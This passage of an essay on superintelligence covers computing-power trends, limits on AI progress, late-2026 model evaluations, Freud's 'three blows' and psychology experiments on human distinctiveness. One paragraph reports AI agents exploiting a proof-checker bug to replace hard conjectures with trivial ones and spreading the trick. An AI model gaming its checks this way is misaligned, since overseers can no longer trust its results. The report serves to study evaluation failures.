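Copies can also share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies each work on a different tax case, and each learns from its case through small adjustments to the numbers inside the program. The developer can average these adjustments and apply the result to every copy, so that each benefits from all thousand cases. People have to put their experience into words to share it, and much of it is lost. Genewein and colleagues caution that sharing has limits, because records of another agent's decisions may not contain enough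 information about cause and effect to teach good decision-making.

Speed and memory are further advantages. Language models can already take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Faster computers could speed up an AI system's reasoning, though not a person's, and extra computers could let the system explore many lines of thought at once.

All these advantages increase with computing power. The same researchers estimate that each year, better hardware multiplies the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. If the trends lasted five years, developers would have the equivalent of 100,000 times as much computing power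 as they have now.

Digital systems may also have disadvantages. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. Machines that exchange data quickly might not need such models, and so might not develop them. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of these models, though nobody knows whether that is enough.

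### What could slow or stop the climb

Shortages could hold back AI development. Developers may run out of high-quality text to train on before 2030, and spending on chips and electricity cannot keep multiplying for ever. Systems can produce some of their own training data, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself, but this is easiest in games and simulations, where a program can check the result. The current approach, based on large neural networks, might also be insufficient, which would stop developers before they reached human-level AI.

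Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the long-standing rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If AI systems could do the research, a company might run 18 times as many of them within hours by moving computers from other work. But the systems would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

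The "abstraction barrier" is a possible obstacle to AI progress near human level. Systems trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The example is suggestive, but the test is severe, since no individual in 1650 could have arrived at the theory either, and humanity needed more than two centuries of observation and argument to do so. A fairer test would let the model make observations and run experiments over many generations.

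Evaluation is another obstacle. To improve a system, developers have to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, which becomes difficult once the answers are beyond human judgement. Automated checking can fail too. In one case that Genewein and colleagues describe, researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others adopted the trick. Some agents reported the cheating but had no means of stopping it. Their reports suggest that AI systems could help to monitor one another.

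Opposition to superintelligence could be an obstacle if accidents or a public backlash led governments to cap AI development, though competition between companies and countries makes such caps less likely. Genewein and colleagues do not estimate how much any of these obstacles matters and treat each as an open research question. But they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, counting large groups of AI systems as well as individual ones.

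### A million median workers against 30,000 experts

Suppose that individual AI systems stopped improving once they matched the median worker, but computers kept getting cheaper. A company might then run a million copies of such a worker for a year. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, so let the copies' rivals be 30,000 experts. The amounts of work are:

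$$1{,}000{,}000 \text{ copies} \times 1 \text{ year} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

$$30{,}000 \text{ experts} \times 10 \text{ years} = 300{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

The copies do more than three times as much work in a tenth of the time. If the task were to summarise every court judgment in a national archive, they would win easily.

But person-years measure only effort, and some work cannot be done in parallel. Suppose a project needs five six-month experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the previous one. The experiments take two and a half years no matter how many people work on the project. The experts have ten years and can finish, but the copies run out of time during or just after the second experiment.

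Other projects depend on an idea that very few people would ever have. Suppose an expert has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the idea in a year's work, and a median worker has a 1 in 10 million chance. If $p$ is that chance, $N$ is the number of person-years, and each person-year is an independent attempt, the probability that somebody finds the idea is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| | Median-level copies | Experts |
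|---|---|---|
| Person-years ($N$) | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance per person-year ($p$) | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number of discoveries ($Np$) | 0.1 | 3 |
| Probability of at least one ($P$) | About 10% | About 95% |

The copies would need about 30 million person-years to match the experts' chance of success. Even that figure is too low, because exact copies are not independent and would tend to try the same approaches and overlook the same possibilities. Developers can give them different instructions, but Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical language models gains from working together. If a median worker could never find the idea, $p$ is zero and no number of copies will find it.

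Somebody also has to recognise the right idea among a million proposals. This is easy if a computer can check each one, as it can with a formal proof, but much harder for new research directions, because judging them may take the same expertise as thinking of them.

The example understates what real AI systems could do in some ways. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system that matched the median worker at its weakest tasks would be far better than that worker at others. Its copies could also share discoveries immediately, and a single manager could communicate with all of them directly. They might also run much faster than people. At thirty times human speed, a million copies would complete 30 million person-years of thinking in a year and match the experts' chance of finding the idea, although the five experiments would still take two and a half years. Genewein and colleagues find it hard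 to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to a superintelligence. That is plausible for work that is mainly thinking and has easily checked results, but less plausible for work that depends on slow experiments or rare insight.

### The systems of late 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day look back on the model as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators were doubtful. They included the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, who said a top score on their latest test would not prove a system was an AGI.

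In mathematics, the model is far above the median person. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" that tier with a score of 98%. A score that high leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so the test can't show how far ahead of mathematicians a system is. The problems also have definite answers, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks that call for judgement.

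METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that covers more kinds of work. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in computing, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's "time horizon". By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. METR's next update came in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report by the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

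Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is equivalent to 300,000 person-years of work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 600 million hours, or 15 million times a 40-hour working week. A time horizon of one working week would have to double about 24 times to reach it, which would take roughly seven years at the reported rate. This is not a forecast, because a time horizon records success half the time on one person's work, whereas a superintelligence would have to outperform a large organisation reliably.

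The models also did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

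Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had found a similar weakness in July's models. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI agent six days to work on each, with $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like the original authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The original authors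 gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the cause is less likely to be one model or the software around it. Newer models have since overtaken both, but METR's results in November suggest that poor judgement remains a problem. The experiment is weak evidence about whether these systems are human-level in the median sense, because few people could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper. It is evidence against calling them superintelligent, because experts in the field can write one.

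Everyday work may also be harder for AI than the tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. Reliability is part of the difficulty. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, it answered only 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to the company's own results, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

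Whether these systems count as AGI therefore depends on the definition. They could plausibly match median human performance on most cognitive tasks, though nobody has published a test broad enough to show whether they do. Their weaknesses in planning and judgement make it hard to argue that they match an educated adult in every area. They are not superintelligent under any definition from Good's onwards, because people still outperform them at important cognitive tasks.

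That could change quickly if AI systems speed up their own development. In November, METR published a study of Anthropic, which develops Claude. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research, though with some uncertainty. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

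## Freud's three blows and the claim of a fourth

The idea that superintelligence humiliates humanity extends an essay by Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *Eine Schwierigkeit der Psychoanalyse*, Freud (1917) tried to explain why so many people rejected his theory of the mind. He thought psychoanalysis faced an emotional difficulty, meaning that people disliked the theory and so were less willing to take an interest in it or believe it. He distinguished this from an intellectual difficulty, which makes a theory hard to understand. In practice, he added, the two have much the same effect, because people struggle to understand a subject they approach without sympathy.

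His explanation starts with *libido*, his term for the energy behind sexual desire and love. At first an infant directs all of it at itself, a state Freud called narcissism. As the child grows, much of the libido passes to other people and things, but some always stays behind. Narcissism in this sense is part of every normal mind and is neither a vice nor a disorder. In a healthy person, libido can move freely between the self and the outside world. Freud compared this to an amoeba, which pushes out parts of its body and can draw them back in.

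Freud then turns from individuals to humanity as a whole and claims that science has hurt its self-love three times. He calls each hurt a *Kränkung*, a German word that usually means an insult or an injury to someone's feelings. The 1920 English translation, *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, uses both "blow" and "injury".

Freud linked the cosmological blow with Copernicus. People had believed that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe, and they took this position as a sign that they were the masters of the world. Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the earth orbits the sun, but he thought the blow fell only when the idea was generally accepted.

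The biological blow came from Darwin. Humans dominated the other animals and then claimed that they alone had reason, an immortal soul and a divine origin. Darwin showed that humans are themselves descended from animals. Freud remarked that small children see no difference between their own nature and an animal's, and that peoples who trace their ancestry to an animal are not offended by the idea. Kinship with animals therefore hurts only people who have already learned to think of themselves as higher beings.

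Freud considered the psychological blow, which came from his own work, the most painful. People assume that they know about everything important in their minds and can control it. Psychoanalysis taught that they cannot fully tame their sexual drives and that much of their mental life is unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house". Freud was not surprised that the ego refused to believe this. The philosopher Schopenhauer had said similar things without provoking the same hostility. Freud thought this was because Schopenhauer had made abstract assertions, while psychoanalysts used evidence that concerned each person individually.

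### From hurt to resistance

In this account, people attach their self-regard to a belief about their place in the world, a scientific discovery destroys the belief, the loss hurts, and people resist the theory responsible. The order of the last three steps is puzzling, because a discovery destroys someone's belief only if that person accepts the discovery, and someone who accepts it is no longer refusing to believe it. There are two ways to repair the account. People may sense what a theory implies and reject it to avoid being hurt, which would explain disbelief, or they may accept the theory and be hurt by it, which would explain aversion.

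Neither repair explains why people oppose superintelligence. Copernicus and Darwin described facts that opposition could not change. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and people may be able to prevent anyone from doing so. Someone who wants to ban it need not be mistaken about any fact, unlike someone who denies evolution. Adding superintelligence to Freud's list hides this difference and makes its opponents look unable to face facts.

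Freud's remarks about Aristarchus and Schopenhauer suggest that an idea hurts only once it is widely accepted and touches people personally. If so, superintelligence should hurt little while it remains a disputed forecast, and more as AI systems take over work that people were proud of doing. A translator whose clients have switched to machine translation would feel the blow before a philosopher who had only read about superintelligence.

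### From kinship with machines to defeat by them

The historian Bruce Mazlish extended the series to machines in a 1967 article, "The Fourth Discontinuity", and a 1993 book of the same name. The article opens with a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a computer sends two scientists the message "I think, therefore I am", according to students' notes in City Tech OpenLab's *After-Class Writing* (2018). Mazlish used "discontinuity" for a gap that people wrongly believe in. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had closed the supposed gaps between people and the universe, people and animals, and the conscious and unconscious mind. Mazlish expected the gap between people and machines to close next.

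Mazlish's *The Fourth Discontinuity* claims that people differ from machines only in degree, according to a 1993 review in Publishers Weekly. Mazlish imagined increasingly mechanical humans becoming a new species, *Homo comboticus*. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer accepted that people and machines had shaped each other's development, but thought the claim that they share the same essential nature would remain a metaphor.

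In *When Species Meet*, a book about people and other animals, Haraway (2008) proposed a fourth wound that she called "informatic or cyborgian". It comes from the merging of living bodies with technology, which leaves no clear boundary between them. She describes a cartoon in which a small dog tells the American Association of Lapdogs that the laptop is the enemy, and says she would like to get both into the same lap. Haraway welcomes such wounds because they weaken the belief that humans stand apart from everything else.

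The philosopher Luciano Floridi credits a fourth revolution to Alan Turing. In *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2014) argues that since Turing, people are no longer at the centre of the world of information. They share it with devices that outperform them at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". These devices succeed largely because people have adapted the world to suit them. Floridi denies that digital systems can think or know anything, but he still finds their abilities humbling. His earlier paper *Artificial intelligence's new frontier* is closer to Mazlish. It describes humans as informational organisms not so different from the clever artefacts they make, and calls this discovery "humbling, but also exciting".

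In 2026 an essayist extended Freud's scheme to superintelligence, calling it a fourth humiliation. The essayist argues that people have accepted the first three blows, and that superintelligence threatens the last basis for their self-love, their intelligence. As evidence, the essay cites the distress of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and people's habit of setting a new test whenever machines pass an old one. The essayist also expects nearly everyone who thinks hard about superintelligence to come close to dread, but I. J. Good thought hard about it and wanted people to build it.

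Resembling a machine is a different humiliation from being surpassed by one. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but this doesn't suggest that people are calculators. A machine with a mind much like a human's, but no cleverer than a six-year-old, would support Mazlish's claim about continuity without surpassing any adult. Researchers could compare reactions to that childlike machine with reactions to one that surpasses everybody through processes nothing like human thought. If only the childlike machine disturbed people, Mazlish's version would be closer to the truth. For being surpassed to count as the fourth humiliation, the superior machine would have to disturb people even if it were nothing like them.

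### Was the centre a place of honour?

Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, argues that Copernicus did not demote humanity, because nobody had thought of the centre of the universe as a place of honour. The belief that he did comes from confusing the literal centre with the figurative one, as in "the centre of attention". In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, so earth, the heaviest element, collects there as mud does at the bottom of a pond.

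Medieval writers saw the earth's central position as unflattering. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides taught that the parts of the universe nearest the centre were the darkest and most inert. Dante put hell inside the earth, with Satan frozen in ice at its centre. As late as 1568, Montaigne wrote that people lived in the "worst and deadest part of the universe", on the lowest storey of the house.

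The early Copernicans thought they were raising the earth's status. Copernicus wrote that God had framed the universe for our sake. Galileo wanted to "ennoble" the earth by placing it in the heavens, and denied that it was the sump where the universe's filth collected. Kepler thought that people had the best view from a moving earth with planets on either side of its orbit. He pitied the inhabitants he imagined on Jupiter and supposed that their four moons were a consolation. In *Copernican myths*, Singham (2007) likewise calls the move away from the centre a promotion.

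The objections Danielson quotes are even more awkward for Freud. In 1615 Cardinal Bellarmine defended the old astronomy by appealing to the Bible and its commentators, and described the earth as very far from heaven. In 1640 John Wilkins, an English supporter of Copernicus, listed his opponents' arguments, including the claim that the earth was made of such vile matter that it had to be in the centre, the worst place. People who argued this way were objecting that Copernicus's theory gave the earth too much honour.

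Part of Freud's account may still be right, because he dated the blow to when the theory became generally accepted, and attitudes had changed by then. From the 1650s some writers connected the old astronomy with human vanity. The French author Fontenelle praised Copernicus for humbling that vanity, and this interpretation became standard during the Enlightenment. Danielson also concedes that the new astronomy bewildered many people, and cites Pascal's fear of the silence of infinite space. But Fontenelle was delighted by the humbling, and Pascal's fear need not have involved wounded pride.

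The evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from learned men, whose views other people may not have shared. People could also have thought the earth a lowly place while believing that God cared about them above all, so their pride may have had nothing to do with astronomy. None of this affects Freud's claim about the biological blow, which is stronger because Darwin did contradict a widespread belief that humans were a separate and higher creation. But many people objected to evolution because it conflicted with the Bible, which is a different reason from injured pride.

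The Copernican case shows that a discovery has no fixed emotional effect. Galileo saw the earth's move from the centre as a promotion, while Fontenelle saw it as a demotion, because they attached different meanings to the centre. How people feel about meeting a superior mind may likewise depend on what they think intelligence is for.

### Outranked by angels

Medieval Christians believed that nine orders of angels ranked between humanity and God. They thought angels were more intelligent than people and understood at once what people had to work out step by step. The literary scholar C. S. Lewis described this hierarchy in *The Discarded Image* (1964), his introduction to medieval literature. He called the medieval picture of the universe "anthropoperipheral", meaning that it put people at the edge. Maimonides likewise warned Jewish readers not to think that the angels existed for their sake.

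Lewis's account suggests that people could believe angels were more intelligent than humans without feeling lasting humiliation, so being outranked in intelligence may not be enough to wound people. The most obvious of several possible reasons is that they based human worth on something else, such as the soul or God's love. If so, superintelligence should hurt most where people treat intelligence as the measure of a person, such as in universities and technology companies, and much less in places like monasteries.

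People also rarely noticed angels in daily life. A scribe could believe that angels were superior without having to compare himself with one, because no angel took his job or corrected his work. A superintelligence could be available on every telephone, which could make such comparisons part of daily life.

Another difference is that people would have made the superintelligence. Being overtaken by one's own creation might be especially humiliating, since makers usually expect to understand and control what they make. But having made it could also soften the blow, since parents are often proud of a child who outdoes them and a teacher may take credit for a brilliant pupil. Psychologists could test this by describing equally capable minds to two groups, telling one group that the mind came from another planet and the other that it came from a laboratory.

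Angels had also outranked people from the beginning, so nobody had lost a position to them. If losing the top rank hurts people, the hurt should fade as generations grow up who have never known humans to be the cleverest beings, but if low rank itself hurts them, it should persist.

Finally, the angels that people admired were on humanity's side. Medieval theologians taught that demons were fallen angels, with minds still far more powerful than a human's, and people were terrified of them. Intellectual superiority cannot explain why people feared demons but not angels, since both had it. The likelier explanation is that demons meant people harm.

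### When every critic is a patient

Freud's scheme protects his own theory from criticism, because rejecting psychoanalysis counts as the resistance that the theory predicts. Even a critic who points out a real mistake can be dismissed as reacting from wounded self-love. Floridi finds the list of revolutions useful but calls Freud's perspective "blatantly self-serving" and suggests putting cognitive science or neuroscience in his place.

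The claim of a fourth humiliation can become just as hard to refute. A defender can say that a software engineer who calmly predicts that superintelligence won't arrive is in denial, that a translator who hates the idea is feeling the wound, and that a researcher who is thrilled by it has escaped the pain by siding with the winner. If every reaction confirms the explanation, none of them is evidence for it, because evidence supports an explanation only if it would be less likely were the explanation false. If wounded pride would lead 60% of people to support a ban, and fear of accidents alone would also lead 60% to support one, we couldn't infer their motive from a poll that found 60% support.

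The list is also misleading because it contains only ideas that its compilers accept. Copernicus and Darwin were right, so anyone listed after them seems likely to be right too. But some humbling ideas were false. Around 1900 the American astronomer Percival Lowell claimed that an older and more advanced civilisation had dug canals on Mars. People who doubted him may have disliked the idea of such a civilisation, but there were no canals. Explaining why people reject a claim does not show whether it is true, and this applies to forecasts of superintelligence too.

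The explanation's clearest testable prediction is that people who most prize human uniqueness should react most strongly to superintelligence, even compared with others who consider it equally dangerous. Researchers would need to measure that attitude before mentioning AI, since people who already dislike AI might otherwise insist on human uniqueness because of that dislike. They would also need to ask what people think makes humans unique, because a clever machine challenges the belief that it is our reason more than the belief that it is our souls.

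A second test would compare superintelligence with an equally dangerous technology that has no intelligence and so would not make people feel outclassed, such as an engineered virus. If people opposed both equally strongly and for the same reasons, wounded pride would add little to the explanation. If they found superintelligence more distressing, danger alone would not explain the difference, and pride would be a good candidate. Experiments on threats to human uniqueness come closer to such tests than Freud did.

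### Where self-regard could go next

In the theory, libido can leave one object and attach itself to another, so people who lose one source of self-regard should be able to find a new one. The 2026 essayist sees this happening after earlier blows, with people coming to love a truth that once seemed to diminish them. Darwin ended *On the Origin of Species* by finding grandeur in the process that had produced humans along with every other living thing. In *Unweaving the Rainbow* (1998), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that Newton's explanation of the rainbow made it more wonderful.

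The essayist doubts that this settles the matter for superintelligence, and cannot say what would replace intelligence. People might find a new purpose, perhaps with help from AI, or simply get used to being outclassed. But the essayist suspects that all these answers still come from the injured pride they are meant to cure, because someone who searches for the one thing machines can never take away still needs to be special.

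Earlier recoveries may be poor precedents for another reason. Danielson suspects, though he admits he cannot prove it, that modern people enjoy the story of Copernicus because it flatters them. He sums up their attitude as "We're truly very special because we've shown that we're not so special." If he is right, people replaced their pride in humanity's place in the universe with pride in the intelligence that discovered what that place was. Superintelligence threatens this newer pride. People could still be proud of having built the machine, but perhaps not for long if, as Good expected, each machine designed a better one.

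## Defending what is thought distinctively human

In Freud's scheme, people who lose one source of self-regard can find another, but the scheme doesn't predict which. Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain rivalry between groups, is more specific. It holds that people take part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and that they judge a group by comparing it with others. They want their own group to compare well and to be recognisably different. If another group becomes too similar, they feel a *distinctiveness threat*, the sense that the boundary between the groups is becoming less clear. They can then compete harder, leave for the other group, or change the basis of comparison, which Tajfel and Turner called *social creativity*. For example, a village whose football team always loses to the next village's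 might decide that fair play matters more than winning.

With AI, the threatened group is humanity. When a machine shows an ability that people had thought of as theirs, such as writing a moving poem, the boundary between people and machines blurs. Nobody can leave the human species, and competing with a machine that keeps improving is discouraging, so people change the basis of the comparison. They can decide that a trait machines lack, such as love, is what really makes someone human, or that writing poems was never so important.

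In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found signs that people promoted other human qualities after an AI program defeated a human champion at the board game Go. In a preliminary study, the defeat threatened people's view of humans as rational and refined. When the researchers then prompted participants to compare humans with machines, they tended to rate qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human and as better in humans than in machines.

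### An article about AI and an article about trees

In the largest test, published in 2023, psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then at Stanford, ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with a list of 20 human attributes, which *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) prints in full. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, and included having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships.

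To check this division, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. But respondents rated humans as more capable of all twenty, including computation, even though a pocket calculator can compute faster and more accurately than any person. Ratings like these may therefore reflect some loyalty to humans, or a loose reading of the question, as well as beliefs about what machines can do.

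In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as love. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to the shared attributes, such as logic, but did not find this.

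The remaining studies tested other explanations. One examined whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect, and another examined whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI raised the ratings. Santoro and Monin called the result the "AI effect".

The result seems solid, but it may not show that readers felt threatened. An article about AI, unlike one about trees, invites readers to think about how people differ from machines. That comparison alone could bring love and humour to mind, without making readers feel that they had lost anything. A better test would compare an article about AI's successes with one about its failures, since both would bring machines to mind.

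In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin explain that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made language models widely known. Few participants can have had a long conversation with an AI system. The two psychologists ask whether people who now use such systems routinely still feel threatened by news of progress.

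### Demoting what machines can do

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments comparing capable machines with weak ones. The experiments concerned agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. All 920 participants were Chinese. The materials mention ChatGPT and its Chinese rival Ernie Bot, so the experiments took place in 2023 or later.

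The first divided 240 people into three groups. One read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about robots in their infancy, and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

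The first two groups differed by a Cohen's *d* of 0.59, meaning the gap between their averages was 0.59 times the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The second experiment, with 350 people, added a measure of distinctiveness threat. The article about capable robots raised this measure from 4.09 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale, a large effect (*d* = 0.84). Ratings of agency again fell, by 0.42 points, while ratings of experience stayed the same. Using mediation analysis, Xu and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the fall, 0.08 points, to distinctiveness threat. In the third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency or that it was not. Those who read that it was enough rated agency as less essential to humans, but which version people read accounted for only 1.4% of the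 variation in ratings.

Santoro and Monin, the American researchers, found that people gave more importance to the traits machines lack, whereas Xu and colleagues, the Chinese researchers, found that people gave less importance to the traits machines share. In both studies, the importance people gave the other traits didn't change. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, earlier studies asked about abilities such as computation and detecting sounds, which people have long thought of as shared with machines and which may have already seemed unimportant. Second, both groups in their own study read about robots, which may have made feelings seem important to everybody, so that the groups didn't differ.

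A third reason is the rating scale, which has robots at one end and humans at the other. Suppose a participant believes that planning is vital to human life, then learns that robots are excellent planners. She may move her answer towards the robots' end because planning now seems essential to them too, even though her view of humans hasn't changed. The shift would then reflect a new belief about robots rather than a defence of humanity. A scale about humans alone, like Santoro and Monin's, would avoid this problem.

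The measure of threat has a similar weakness. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines", but somebody could agree strongly and be delighted. The wounded-pride explanation holds that people think the boundary is blurring and that this hurts them, and the measure records only the first.

Other recent work has not settled the matter. In *Unity without uniformity*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to generative AI, which they regard as a symbolic threat to human distinctiveness, meaning one to identity rather than to jobs or safety. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* covers six studies of whether people would work with humanlike AI. In the study that measured threats to human uniqueness, participants answered the questions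 about threat after saying whether they would work with the robot, so reluctance might have caused the sense of threat rather than the reverse.

Esade's *The invisible shift* summarises research by the psychologist Adam Waytz that comes closer to measuring what people do. Graduating science and engineering students who read that AI was taking human jobs were more likely to highlight their creativity on their résumés. Professional graphic designers who learned that automation threatened their jobs were more likely to enrol in online courses on design thinking or creative problem-solving than in technical training. Social identity theory predicts these choices, but ordinary prudence would also explain them, since people who expect machines to take over technical work have good reason to learn something else, whatever they think makes humans distinctive.

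### Paintings labelled as the work of machines

Creativity may be hard to defend as distinctively human, because machines now make pictures and music. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on how people respond to such work, with 1,708 participants. Participants saw an artwork labeled as made by either a human or an AI system. They liked the same work less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when the label named an AI.

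The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, as the wounded-pride explanation would predict. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) quotes Millet and colleagues' full definition of this belief, which includes the idea that creativity is the essence of being human.

But the researchers did not assign these beliefs to people, and someone who believes that only humans can be creative could mark down the AI picture without feeling hurt, simply because the belief implies that the picture isn't creative. To test whether hurt feelings play a part, researchers could ask the same people to judge AI pictures before and after a convincing demonstration of machine creativity. Believers who don't feel hurt should revise their view, while those who do should cling to it or find fault with the demonstration.

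The bias is well established. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* reports a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij of nearly 200 effect sizes, which found that knowing an image is AI-generated makes people respond to it less favourably and even changes how they see its colours and brightness. The causes are less clear. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* cites other research in which moral disgust and a sense that the work was inauthentic helped explain the reaction. A viewer may value a portrait partly because one person looked closely at another, just as people value a letter from a friend more than an identical one from a stranger. A machine's portrait would lack that value for her even if she had never thought about humanity's place in the world.

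### Can social creativity reduce resistance?

None of these experiments measured whether people wanted to stop AI. Social creativity may well make them less likely to want that, because someone who doesn't mind machines reasoning better than he does, since he thinks love is what matters, has one less reason to support a ban. Xu and colleagues warn that the strategy could fail if robots copied every human characteristic, which might lead to hostility and resistance to technology.

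A superintelligence need not go that far, because few of Santoro and Monin's ten distinctive attributes are cognitive tasks. Being funny is one, and giving sound moral advice might be another, but feeling happy and loving somebody are not. People who base their sense of humanity on feeling could therefore see a machine pass every test of intelligence and still regard what they value most as distinctively human, as long as they did not come to believe that the machine had feelings too.

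Such a belief could make human beings seem less human. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a machine that seems to have emotions can have this effect. They explain it through *assimilation*, in which thinking about one thing shifts a person's judgement of another towards it. After thinking about a politician in a scandal, for example, people trust politicians in general less. When a machine seems to have a mind like a human's, people start to think of machines and humans together. The machine still seems to have less of a mind than a person does, so people come to see humans as having less of one too.

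In one experiment, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by describing either its astonishing emotional abilities or its emotional limitations. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mature human being. Reading about emotional AI raised the rating of AI from 27 to 41 and lowered the stranger's from 83 to 78. Next, the participants read an article about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and entered a draw for a gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Of those who had read about emotional AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

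Intelligence alone did not have this effect. In another experiment, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions, an AI system that made intricate medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarised surveys. They then answered questions about people in general on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant a more dehumanised view. The average score was 3.12 in the therapist group, 2.92 in the diagnosis group and 2.86 in the survey group. The last two scores are too close to show a difference.

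When a machine was very unlike a human, the effect reversed. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of a robot either dancing, which seems emotional, or doing parkour. Among participants who read an ordinary description of the robot, those who saw it dance had a more dehumanised view of people than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99). Among participants who also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, those who saw it dance had the less dehumanised view (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill call this *contrast*. The robot's strange abilities placed it outside the human category, and people looked more human beside it.

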